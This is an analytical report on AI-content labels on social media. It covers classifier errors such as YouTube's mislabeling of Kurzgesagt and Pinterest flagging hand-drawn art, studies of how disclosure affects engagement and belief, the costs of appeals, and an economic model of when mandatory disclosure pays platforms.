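The best-documented mistake since May came from a different YouTube system, which limits the reach of low-quality AI videos. In July 2026, the science animation channel Kurzgesagt noticed strange changes in its view counts, and a video about microscopic predators had some of the worst numbers in the channel's history. YouTube confirmed that it had wrongly flagged the video as AI-generated (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*). The channel's flat, simple drawing style is common online and AI generators often produce it, which may have caused the error.

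Kurzgesagt found out because it studied its statistics and had contacts at YouTube. YouTube notifies creators when it automatically puts a label on or below the video player, but a creator whose video reaches fewer people may never learn that a classifier was responsible. Other channels have said that the same thing happened to them. These complaints show that errors occur, but the error rate can't be calculated from them because nobody outside YouTube knows how many videos the system checked.

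YouTube does not appear to have published its classifier's false positive rate, the number of labels it has added automatically or the number that creators have reversed. The share of reversed labels would be a poor measure of accuracy, because dishonest creators remove correct labels and some honest ones never notice wrong ones. YouTube could get a better estimate by running the classifier on its many years of videos uploaded before realistic AI video existed, since any it flagged as photorealistic AI would be false positives. The rate might be higher for new uploads, which look different partly because phones now process footage heavily, but the test would show whether the rate is closer to 2% or to 0.1%.

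## What a label does to engagement

If a correct AI label leads people to like, share or watch a post less, creators have a reason to hide their use of AI, and platforms may have a reason not to label posts they have already recognized as AI-made. Engagement might fall because viewers respond less warmly to a labeled post, or because the platform's ranking software shows it to fewer people. Researchers have measured viewers' responses many times, and the results range from no change to a large fall. They have hardly tested the effect on ranking.

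### Fewer likes on TikTok

The best evidence about real behavior comes from TikTok. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how people responded to posts before and after TikTok began requiring creators to disclose AI content, then used online experiments to test how disclosure affects viewers. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to a summary in the newsletter Science Says, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

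Posts that viewers knew to be AI-made received 7% to 8% fewer likes and scored 7% lower on a combined measure of comments and shares. The paper's abstract gives no figures, so these come from the newsletter's reading of the full text.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the label's effect from other changes around the time of the rule. Viewers may have been growing tired of AI videos anyway. Creators also chose whether to disclose, and those who did may have been posting different videos from those who didn't. Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning who sees the disclosure. The 2026 version of *Made with AI* (Carney et al.) includes eight experiments, up from six in the 2025 version. The researchers preregistered all of them, recording their plans before collecting the data. Disclosure reduced engagement in the experiments too, which makes it much more likely that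 the label caused at least part of the fall on TikTok.

Carney and colleagues trace the fall in engagement to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that viewers feel with a creator who doesn't know them. Viewers who learn that AI made a post assume that its creator put less work into it. They then feel less connected to the creator and are less likely to respond. According to Science Says, viewers thought creators had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers tested and rejected other explanations, including lower quality and a general dislike of AI. In 2025 they wrote that disclosure weakens the bond by signaling less effort, but in the published version they attribute the weaker bond to effort only "in part".

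The fall disappeared when the disclosed tool seemed difficult to use, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters, a set of AI photo effects. Viewers still knew that the creator had used AI, so dislike of AI alone can't explain the result. But platforms' labels don't indicate effort, so someone who spent a week adding AI effects to a short film gets the same label as someone who typed one sentence into a generator, and has to explain the difference in the caption.

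The finding applies mainly to individual creators people follow for their personality. Science Says notes that the label may do less harm to accounts where viewers expect AI, or to technical posts from institutions, where people don't look for a personal bond.

### Emotional posts lose more than factual ones

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments on how the loss of engagement depends on the type of post and on how much AI did. The experiments had 325 and 371 paid participants, recruited through Prolific. Participants looked at Instagram profiles with pictures labeled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some posts were emotional, such as a travel influencer sharing a sunset, and others were factual, such as an explanation of a product feature.

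In Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' university, the AI labels lowered emotional engagement, meaning how strongly people responded to the content, by these amounts compared with the human-created label:

| Type of post | Labeled AI-enhanced | Labeled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | about 24 percentage points | about 46 percentage points |
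| Factual | about 13 percentage points | about 27 percentage points |

In both rows, the "AI-enhanced" label did about half as much damage as "AI-generated", and emotional posts lost nearly twice as much as factual ones. Wessel's explanation, which is close to that of Carney and colleagues, is that people use social media to connect with other people, so they react most strongly when an emotional post no longer seems to have a person behind it.

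The researchers also varied when people learned about the AI, using only emotional posts. For AI-enhanced posts, telling participants afterward got a better response than showing the label from the start, and removed about 13 points of the loss. Late disclosure did not help fully generated posts, perhaps because viewers felt deceived. Instagram puts the notice about an AI edit in a menu, so most viewers learn about it late or never, and photographers probably lose very little engagement on lightly edited pictures.

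These losses are much larger than the 7% on TikTok, but the percentages describe participants' feelings, not likes. Participants also said they were less likely to interact with AI-labeled posts. The comparison pictures carried a "human-created" label, while ordinary photographs in real feeds have none. That label may have made people warmer toward those pictures, in which case part of the gap is a reward for human work and not a penalty for AI. The groups were also small. If each of the 325 people saw only one combination of label and post type, about 54 saw each, so the order of the effects is more trustworthy than their exact size.

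### Experiments that found little change

Besides measuring belief, Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to share, like or comment on the misleading post they had seen, or look for more information about its topic. The "AI-Generated" label barely affected the answers. It lowered willingness to like the post by 0.02 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.03 in the other, and willingness to share it by 0.04 and 0.07. None of these differences was statistically significant.

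Labels that suggested deception had more effect. In the first experiment, the words "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" made people less willing to like and share the post. In the second, which used different wordings, the effects were smaller, and many lost significance after Wittenberg and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A label about origin, the kind platforms mostly use, therefore seems to reduce engagement less than a warning about harm.

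Other null results are less informative. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 university students AI images with short, medium or detailed labels. The amount of detail didn't change how likely the students were to like, share or comment, though they found detailed labels clearer. But every AI image had a label, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of adding one. The result suggests that a platform that already labels a post could explain more without losing much engagement.

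In AI Forensics' 2025 sample of TikTok search results, Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI videos. They measured real likes and comments, but every video was among the top 30 results for a hashtag, so any that had failed because of their labels would probably be missing from the sample. Likes also vary so much between videos that a 7% gap would be undetectable in a sample that small.

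Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement instead of lowering it, though it also lowered viewers' opinion of the quality. Curiosity could explain both effects, and people who argue in the comments about whether AI should make videos also count as engaged.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a 7% fall is hard to detect in a survey. Suppose 30% of people would like a post without a label. A 7% fall would reduce that to about 28%, a difference of roughly 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 7,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Wittenberg and colleagues had around 650 to 730. On the same assumption, their margin of error for likes includes falls of up to about a fifth. Their experiments are good evidence against a very large effect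 from a plain AI label but are compatible with the fall on TikTok.

The studies also differ in what participants saw. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single misleading post, so labels could not reduce engagement by weakening a bond with a creator the participant followed. Seeger and colleagues showed participants whole Instagram profiles, where such a bond could at least begin to form. Viewers' experience also seems to matter. In a large field experiment reported in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, people who had dealt with computer-generated influencers before engaged more with very realistic ones that disclosed AI than with less humanlike ones. People with no such experience reacted negatively to the realistic ones.

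A label's effect also depends on whether people notice it. Wittenberg and colleagues put their label in a small banner under the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of the people who read a text with an AI label reported that it had mentioned a source. If a label lowers engagement by 7% among people who notice it and only 42% do, the average fall is about 3%. People scrolling through a feed may notice labels even less often than paid participants looking at one post.

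A label's wording probably has its own effect on engagement. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared clear, ambiguous and missing labels in two experiments with 760 people, using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. They concluded that ambiguous labels put people off the content. If viewers find "AI info" ambiguous, Meta's 2024 switch to that wording may have reduced the harm to retouched photographs while making the label worse for people who openly post AI art.

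The reported loss in advertising is larger than in any of the results on likes. The IAB, an online advertising trade body, found that AI labels cut ad clicks by a third, according to MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third* (2026). The IAB opposes labels where AI use poses no risk of deception, and its members would benefit from fewer labels, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But a larger drop is plausible because clicking on an ad requires more trust than liking a video.

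People don't seem to avoid AI content when nobody tells them what it is. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used a detector to give 995,629 LinkedIn posts an AI score from 0 to 1. Compared with the same author's other posts, a post that scored 0.1 higher had 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because such posts were longer and had fewer links. The study covers only text, and the detector makes mistakes, but the result fits the idea that viewers respond badly to knowing AI was involved more than to the content itself.

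### What platforms say about reach and earnings

Creators worry about how both viewers and platforms will respond to an AI label. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a creator of finance posts for Instagram who used generative fill to adapt magazine images and did not disclose it. The creator feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was synthetic and scroll past. GearBriefly (2026), a small site covering the creator economy, reports that some creators avoid labels because they believe labels automatically reduce a video's reach.

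TikTok, YouTube and Instagram say that disclosing AI use doesn't reduce distribution. In a 2024 copy of its support page, TikTok promised that declaring AI "won't affect the distribution of your video" if the video follows its rules, and GearBriefly found the same assurance in May 2026. YouTube promises more broadly that disclosure "won't limit a video's audience or impact its eligibility to earn money". Instagram has said that creators who add the "AI-generated profile" label themselves will see no change in distribution, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*.

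These promises cover less than they seem to, because a video can remain eligible for advertising and still earn less if fewer people watch it. YouTube has begun to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, and it requires musicians to declare them. Musicians deciding whether to answer honestly may see little difference between declaring a track and having it excluded, even though the declaration doesn't cause the exclusion.

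Ranking software can also reduce the reach of labeled posts without any rule about labels, because it responds to how people react. Suppose a platform shows a video to one group of viewers after another, and sets the size of each group in proportion to the previous group's response. If a label lowers the response by 7% every time, the sixth group will be 30% smaller than it would have been without the label. Real ranking software weighs many other signals, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. TikTok's statement about its AI setting could therefore be true even if labeled videos reached fewer people.

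TikTok also lets viewers choose to see more or less AI content. It says this setting adjusts the range of videos in a feed without removing AI content entirely. If the setting relies on creators' declarations to identify AI videos, an honest creator will lose some of the viewers who choose to see less, while an undeclared video might still reach them.

No independent test appears to have settled whether labels reduce reach. Researchers would need to post similar videos with and without a label and count how many people the platform showed them to. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the data large platforms officially offer researchers leaves out AI labels. Creators can't easily tell from their own statistics either. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* describes creators who had to guess whether a post did badly because of its quality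 or because Instagram had demoted it.

Instagram limits the reach of a lot of synthetic content. EU law requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and Rijsbosch and colleagues looked at Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026. About 9% concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of it. But the database doesn't record labels, so we can't tell from it whether declaring content synthetic made demotion more or less likely. Much of this content may have broken other rules, such as those against fraud or nudity.

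### What a creator loses by disclosing

The best single estimate is that disclosure reduces likes by 7% to 8% for someone who posts realistic AI videos under their own name. The reduction is probably larger for emotional posts by people with a devoted following, and close to zero for factual posts or for edits whose labels few people see. The effect on income is less certain, because creators earn from views and sponsors, and nobody has published a good estimate of how labels affect either.

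Instagram now cuts the reach of accounts that feature an AI-generated person but lack the "AI-generated profile" label, MediaPost reports. Suppose that adding the label shrinks such an account's audience by 7% and that being caught without it shrinks the audience by half. Leaving the label off then keeps more of the audience on average only if the chance of detection is below 14%. In the September 2026 experiment, Instagram labeled 14 of 17 files that came straight from popular generators, so an account that posts such files unaltered is probably easy to detect and would do better to add the label. An account that strips out the provenance data first may be much less likely to be caught.

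According to iGeeksBlog's *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles*, Instagram hasn't disclosed how much it reduces the reach of AI-generated profiles that lack the required label. Creators can regain their reach by adding the label after Instagram catches them. If their reach recovers within days, some will reasonably leave the label off until they are caught.

### Why the platform loses less

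When a label makes someone scroll past a video, the creator loses a viewer, but the viewer usually stays on the platform. Suppose 100 people see a labeled video and the label makes seven of them skip it. If six of the seven watch another video of about the same length, the creator has lost 7% of the audience and the platform about 1% of the viewing time. The platform can still show those six the same ads.

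Labels reduce viewing time more when viewers have nothing equally good to switch to. When a few posts in a feed have labels, people can easily choose the others. If most posts had them, viewers who dislike AI content would have to watch it anyway or close the app, and the platform would lose their time only if they closed it. A platform with a large share of synthetic videos therefore has more reason to worry about labels than one whose users mostly post photographs of their friends.

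Movement between posts also makes the 7% harder to interpret. Suppose a feed has equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled posts, and each would have received 100 likes without labels. If labels move seven likes from each labeled post to an unlabeled one, the labeled posts end up with 93 and the others with 107. A researcher comparing the two would measure a 13% gap, although the labeled posts lost only 7% and the platform lost no likes.

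To measure its own loss of engagement, a platform would have to show labels to some users, hide them from others, and compare how long each group stays over several weeks. Platforms routinely test other design changes this way, but none appears to have published the result of such a test for AI labels.

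## What a wrong label costs creators, audiences and platforms

A wrong AI label probably reduces likes about as much as a correct one, because viewers react to the label and usually can't see how the work was made. It also causes problems that a correct label doesn't. The creator may have to prove that the work is real, viewers may doubt something true, and the platform has to deal with any complaints.

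### Hand-drawn work on Pinterest

Pinterest is the best-documented case outside Instagram. Its labels at first relied on the IPTC source type, a metadata field, according to IPTC, which cited Pinterest's help pages. A scanned pencil drawing normally has no AI entry in that field, so it was unlikely to get a label.

On 30 April 2025, after several months of testing, Pinterest introduced a broader labeling system worldwide. According to Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025), the system reads metadata and also runs classifiers, which can flag an image that carries no marker. The label "AI modified" appears in the bottom left corner when someone opens the image. It covers both images generated entirely by AI and images retouched with an AI tool, so a viewer who sees it on a drawing can't tell whether the artist supposedly generated the drawing or only retouched it. Pinterest conceded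 that the systems "aren't perfect" and set up an appeals process.

In the same announcement, Pinterest said it would test a "see fewer" option that reduces how often it recommends AI images in categories such as beauty and art. Parents can now also limit AI content in their teenagers' feeds (Grace L., 2026, *Pinterest Parental Controls Now Limit AI Content for Teens*). Pinterest has not made clear whether these filters use the same classifiers as the labels. If they do, Pinterest would also show a mislabeled drawing less often to people who asked for less AI content, and those people are probably the most likely to buy hand-drawn work.

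By early 2026 artists were complaining about Pinterest's AI labels. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* quotes an illustrator whose Reddit post described an "endless loop". Pinterest would label a new drawing "AI modified", remove the label after the illustrator appealed, then label the next drawing. This had happened three times, and each appeal took 24 to 48 hours. The illustrator sells on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, and advertises the work as "100% hand-drawn". One image was marked both "Hand Drawn" and "AI modified".

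Another artist, Min Zakuga, told 404 Media that Pinterest had labeled drawings 10 to 13 years old, which predate AI image generators. She said that artists have to prove they didn't use AI and may still lose the appeal. If her dates are right, those labels are almost certainly errors. Pinterest could avoid some of them without a better classifier by exempting images posted before such generators existed, though this wouldn't help with old drawings posted recently.

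The illustrator's loop would be expected if an appeal corrects one image but leaves the classifier unchanged, because the next drawing in the same style gets a similar score. Pinterest could break the loop by taking an artist's successful appeals into account. Each one makes it less likely that the next flagged drawing is AI-made, so under the threshold rule the platform should require a higher score before labeling that artist's work. Someone could exploit this by building a good record with real drawings and then posting synthetic ones, but occasional checks would limit that.

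Only two of the artists in the article describe wrong labels. The others object to Pinterest removing harmless posts or filling their feeds with AI images. Pinterest's statement that a human reviews appeals was about removed posts, so it doesn't show who reviews appeals against labels. The two artists' reports are good evidence that the classifier repeatedly mislabels some artists' work, but they don't show how many artists are affected. Pinterest does not appear to have published an error rate or the number of appeals it receives.

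### Time, reach and reputation

The best-documented loss for creators is time, though the amounts seem modest. If an illustrator posts 100 drawings a year, Pinterest wrongly labels 30, and each appeal takes ten minutes to write, the appeals would take five hours a year. They would take much longer if the artist had to dig out old sketches to prove authorship. The delay may matter more, because each mislabeled drawing would carry the wrong label for its first day or two.

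Platform rules allow for reduced reach, but there are hardly any documented cases of a wrong label reducing a particular creator's reach. Under Meta's December 2026 rule, creators get a notice when the platform limits the reach of a post it has flagged. Harrison Dupré reports that accounts which consistently post unlabeled AI content will also stop appearing in recommendations to new people. A photographer whose real pictures are repeatedly flagged could therefore lose reach for all of them, including those the classifier judged correctly. Meta has not made clear whether a successful review also clears the earlier flag from the account's record. Hutchinson expects that the wider enforcement could produce more false positives, but the rule is only days old, and no case of a real photograph losing reach under it seems to be on record. The clearest confirmed loss remains Kurzgesagt's on YouTube,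 though nobody has published how many views the channel lost to the error.

Instagram can also mistake a real person's profile for that of an AI-generated person. It then stops recommending the profile until the owner adds the "AI-generated profile" label or wins an appeal, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. A real person who added the label would be falsely presenting themselves to followers as AI-generated.

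For posts too, a photographer whose real picture is wrongly flagged can easily get its reach back by falsely declaring that it was made with AI. Viewers then see an AI label on a real picture, apparently confirmed by the photographer. In Meta's records, the classifier's mistake may look like a correct detection. If Meta uses declarations to measure or train its classifier, such cases would make the classifier seem more accurate than it is and could teach it to repeat the error.

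Damage to reputation is mostly alleged. The Etsy seller said the label undermined the "no AI" brand, and photographers made similar complaints when Instagram put "Made with AI" on their pictures in 2024, but none of them appears to have reported a figure for lost sales, clients or followers. Such losses are plausible. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) held five online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the US, and half the participants said they would see an image more negatively if it had an AI label. This matters most to people who market their work as made without AI, because the label contradicts that claim.

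### What labels do to belief

After the focus groups, Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in April 2025, about half in the EU and half in the US. Each person saw 24 simulated social media posts, most of them taken from fact-checking sites, and said whether they believed the claim in each. The posts paired true or false claims with real or AI images, with six posts for each combination.

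The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw no labels. Another saw a small "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on no real images. For the last group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the real images were wrongly labeled "AI-Generated".

The paper reports its results mainly as a regression model. The table shows the share of people who would believe each kind of claim, calculated from that model for a typical participant and post. Each number could be off by a percentage point or two because the published figures are rounded.

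| Kind of post | No labels | Correct labels | Labels with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, real image | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, real image | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as platforms and lawmakers hope. But they also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and that drop was larger in percentage points. People also became more likely to believe false claims with real images, which had no label in the group with correct labels. All three changes were statistically significant when both label groups were combined and compared with the group that saw no labels. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none.

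This is most likely because participants used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that some people assume the platform has checked every post, and so take a missing label as a sign that the content can be trusted. An old photograph with a false caption then seems more credible because other posts are labeled.

The experiment exaggerates some features of a real feed, since half the images were AI-made and half the claims were false. The researchers also wrote the captions for the true claims paired with AI images, because they found too few real posts of that kind. Participants knew their task was to spot false claims, and the researchers had blurred the account names. On a real feed, people would scroll faster and notice fewer labels, but they would also know whether a picture came from a stranger or a newspaper.

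### A real news photograph with an AI label

The bottom row of the table comes closest to a direct test. Some of the real images were news photographs, including an Associated Press picture used with a true claim about saving ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington. In the group with errors, two of the six real images with true claims were wrongly labeled "AI-Generated". Belief in these claims was about two percentage points lower than in the group with correct labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

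The two-point difference is an average over six posts, only two of which were mislabeled. If the wrong labels caused the whole difference, they lowered belief in the mislabeled posts by about five points. The experiment collected only about 900 judgments of those posts, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of more than ten points.

An experiment on text suggests an effect of similar size. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults either a one-sided or a balanced news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a small AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced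 interest in the policy but not support for it. The researchers assigned both the version and the note at random, so the note caused the difference. A false note would presumably have the same effect.

The published results imply a penalty of about 0.08 points for people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. In mid-2024, when the survey was done, about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Readers are now more used to it, so the same note might do less damage today.

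Together, these studies suggest that a wrong AI label on a real news photograph reduces the share of viewers who believe the story by a few percentage points. If 700,000 people saw the picture and noticed the label, a five-point drop would mean 35,000 fewer believed the story. The effect should be stronger when the picture is the only evidence, as when a single passerby films a beating. Some focus group participants thought wrong labels on real images were easy to catch because other pictures of the same event would exist, as they often do for a rally.

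The survey asked people whether they believed the claim, but photographers also worry about whether people think the picture is real, which the survey didn't measure. A viewer could accept that the ballots burned and still assume the photograph was AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gamage and others in which all ten label designs made people think the content was AI-generated or edited. Belief that the picture is real may therefore fall much further than belief in the story.

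### Real events dismissed as fake

People can also deny a real recording by calling it AI. This gets easier as fakes become more common, and researchers call the advantage it gives liars the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already told journalists that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

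A false claim that real content is AI-generated can persuade people even on a platform that labels nothing, because they know realistic fakes exist. A wrong label would make the claim more persuasive, since the person making it could point to the platform's own judgment. There seems to be no documented case of this so far, although Instagram and Pinterest have both put AI labels on plenty of real work. Those errors mostly affected ordinary photography and art, which nobody had a strong motive to discredit.

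Mansour, of Meta's Oversight Board, writes that exposure to so much falsehood has led many people to doubt even genuine reporting, but he gives no measurements. Convincing fakes without labels probably contribute more to this doubt than real pictures with wrong labels, because people see far more of the fakes.

In the British experiment, the ChatGPT note lowered trust in the article but did not make readers more concerned about misinformation in online news. This is evidence against labels causing a broad loss of trust, but the experiment tested one label on one article, and dozens of labels a day might have a different effect. Participants in one focus group worried that wrong labels on historical photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust. A platform could reduce that risk by exempting well-known archive images, which software can match against a database.

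### Appeals, complaints and departures

Platforms publish almost nothing about what wrong labels cost them, but a rough calculation suggests that reviewing appeals could be expensive. In the earlier example of a million uploads, a classifier that flags 2% of real posts produces 80,000 correct labels and 18,000 wrong ones. Suppose that a fifth of the wrongly labeled creators appeal, along with one in twenty of the correctly labeled ones. Staff then have 7,600 appeals to review, more than half of them from people whose label was right. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, that costs about $12,700 per million uploads. A platform with 50 million uploads a day would spend about $230 million a year.

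At the stricter setting, which flags only 0.1% of real posts, the same assumptions give 2,280 appeals per million uploads and a cost of about $70 million a year. The appeal rates are guesses, but the comparison shows that a platform with human review saves money by labeling less. It can also avoid most of the expense by letting creators remove labels themselves, as YouTube does, or by making appeals slow and discouraging. Pinterest laid off 15% of its staff as part of a shift toward AI in the month 404 Media published its article, but it isn't known whether any of them handled appeals.

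Public complaints have had more visible effects than appeals. Photographers' objections in 2024 led Meta to rename its label and then move it for edited pictures within a few months. The photographers were easy for reporters to find and could show the mislabeled picture next to the original. Illustrators on Pinterest have had less success, and according to gen-ai.news, Instagram was again labeling ordinary edited photos in September 2026. Bad publicity evidently gets particular errors fixed but hasn't prevented new ones.

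Some artists are leaving platforms because of AI, but no report seems to describe anyone leaving over a wrong label. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) relays a CNN report about artists who are losing business to AI-made art and fear that AI will copy their work. Eva Toorenent, an artist interviewed by 404 Media, took her art off Pinterest because the company would use public images to train its own generator.

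Leaving a platform is also hard for the creators whose work is most likely to be mislabeled. Tiana Oreglia, who was fighting Pinterest over removed posts, told 404 Media that she had thought about leaving but had spent ten years building her collection of reference images. A photographer with 50,000 Instagram followers can't take them to another site. Platforms can therefore annoy established creators for a long time before losing them. The artists they lose may be new ones who never start posting, and departure statistics wouldn't count them.

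### Do errors make the label worthless?

Some people regard wrong labels as a minor problem that mostly affects a small group of vocal professionals, and the survey gives this view some support. Of the participants who had seen labels, 33.6% thought leaving an AI image unlabeled was the worse error, 17.4% thought wrongly labeling a real one was worse, and 47.5% considered them equally bad. About three quarters wanted AI labels on social media, even though most expected users to lose trust in the system if they learned of errors.

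Others argue that errors ruin the label for everyone. According to gen-ai.news, a label on an ordinary vacation photo edited in Canva "trains users to ignore it", and inconsistent labels are worse than none. The site offers no evidence, and the survey suggests that viewers rarely notice individual errors. Among people who saw only correct labels, 48.9% had the impression that some real images were wrongly labeled, compared with 52.8% of those who did see wrong labels. If viewers can hardly tell a system with errors from one without, a few more errors won't change their opinion of it much, though news stories about errors could.

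Labels can also lose their value for reasons other than distrust, and the survey's results here are less reassuring. Correct labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images from 16% to 12%, but when some labels were missing or wrong, belief was 16%, the same as with no labels. The difference between the two label groups was statistically significant. The experiment can't show which kind of error was responsible. The missing labels on AI images probably accounted for much of the effect, since a fake without a label looks more trustworthy when other fakes have one. The wrong labels may also have led people to think that a label meant little.

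The effect of errors also depends on where they occur. In the earlier example with 10% AI content, a label raises the chance that a post is AI-made from 10% to 82%, so it is very informative. In a wedding photographers' group or on a board of pencil drawings, where AI images may be rare, most labels could be wrong. The members are also better than most people at recognizing real work, so they would notice the errors and quickly learn to ignore the label. The vocal professionals would therefore be the first to find that the label no longer works in their field, though it may still work well elsewhere.

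Labeling news photos from war zones could help or harm overall, because the share of fakes varies so much between events. Labels are worthwhile only if few real pictures get them, and each error does more harm there. But a platform that raises its threshold to protect real pictures will leave more fakes unlabeled, and those may do more than wrong labels to cancel the benefit of labeling. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varies the two errors separately, which would show how many missing labels a platform should accept to avoid one wrong label.

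## When labeling pays the platform and when it does not

Labels reduce engagement somewhat and create some work on appeals, but they can also discourage people from filling the feed with poor AI posts. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model of the tradeoff between lost engagement and deterrence.

### Creators who can hide their use of AI

Each creator in the model makes one post, by hand or with AI. A handmade post costs c and has a quality of 1. An AI post costs d × c, where d is between 0 and 1, and has a quality of v, which can be below or above 1. Better posts hold more attention, so a handmade post brings revenue of 1 and an unlabeled AI post brings v. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue and the creator gets the rest. Wu and colleagues put r at 30% to 45% for the big platforms.

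The platform's detector classifies a post correctly with probability b, whether the post is handmade or AI. Labeling an AI post reduces revenue from v to f × v. The factor f differs between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. In the model, every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally common.

Suppose the platform doesn't ask creators to declare AI. A creator earns (1 − r) − c by working by hand and (1 − r)[b × f × v + (1 − b) × v] − d × c by using AI. If r = 0.3, c = 0.5, d = 0.5, b = 0.6 and v = 1, a creator with f = 0.6 earns 0.20 by hand and 0.28 with AI, and so chooses AI. The platform, however, gets 0.30 from the handmade post and 0.23 from the AI one, because it shares the revenue loss when a post is labeled but not the creator's savings on production.

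A platform can try to prevent this by requiring creators to declare AI. Creators then have three options:

| Creator's choice | What the creator earns |
|---|---|
| Work by hand | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and declare it | (1 − r) × f × v − d × c |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − r)[b(f × k × v − p) + (1 − b) × v] − d × c |

Here k represents the further loss of trust when the platform catches someone hiding AI, and p is a fine, which can be reduced reach, lost ad income or removal. Suppose k = 0.8, so that being caught lowers the post's value by another 20%. With no fine, the same creator would earn 0.17 by declaring AI and 0.23 by hiding it. With a fine of 0.11, hiding it would earn 0.19. The creator would then go back to working by hand, which earns 0.20, and the platform would get its 0.30.

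### When better detection pays

The platform's total profit depends on how many creators choose AI. Without a declaration rule, and as long as some creators use AI and others don't, Wu and colleagues give it as

r × [(1 − r)² × (2bv + (1 − v)²) − c² × (1 − d)²] / [2b × (1 − r)² × v].

Once AI is good enough for every creator to use it, profit is simply (2 − b) × r × v / 2. With the same numbers as before, the formulas give these profits:

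| AI quality v | No rule, detector 60% accurate | No rule, detector 90% accurate | Mandatory declaration, detector 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.392 |

If nobody used AI, the platform would earn 0.300. When AI posts are poor, a better detector recovers part of the shortfall from that figure by persuading more creators to work by hand. When AI posts are twice as good as handmade ones, a better detector reduces the platform's profit by 11%, because viewers enjoy labeled posts less and a quarter of creators return to handmade work, which earns less. With these numbers, a better detector starts to reduce profit when v, the quality of AI posts relative to handmade ones, exceeds about 1.36. This threshold is above 1 because creators use AI to save on costs even when their audience will respond badly to the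 label.

A mandatory declaration rule pays over almost the same range, from a v of about 0.64 to about 1.36. Wu and colleagues describe this as the region where AI quality and cost savings are both moderate. By their own equations, nobody uses AI below the lower limit, so the rule does nothing there. They instead explain that limit by saying that the rule suppresses the use of poor AI for too little gain. The range shrinks when AI saves less money. If AI cut production costs by a tenth instead of half, the rule would pay only for a v between about 0.93 and 1.07.

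Creators as a group always lose from the rule. At v = 1 their total income falls 11%, from 0.274 to 0.245, and that loss is more than twice the platform's gain. Viewers get more transparency, since unlabeled AI falls from 24% of all posts to none, but the average quality of the feed rises only if AI work is worse than handmade work.

### A smaller discount

With f spread evenly from 0 to 1, a label halves an AI post's revenue on average, whereas Carney and colleagues measured a 7% to 8% fall in likes on TikTok. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's error, because the creators who use AI and declare it are the ones with forgiving audiences. At v = 0.8 with mandatory declaration, the average loss among those who declare is about 10%, close to the TikTok figure. But the model also depends on there being a large group of creators whose audiences would punish a label severely, because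 those are the creators a label deters. The experiments provide some evidence of such a group among creators of emotional posts and very little elsewhere.

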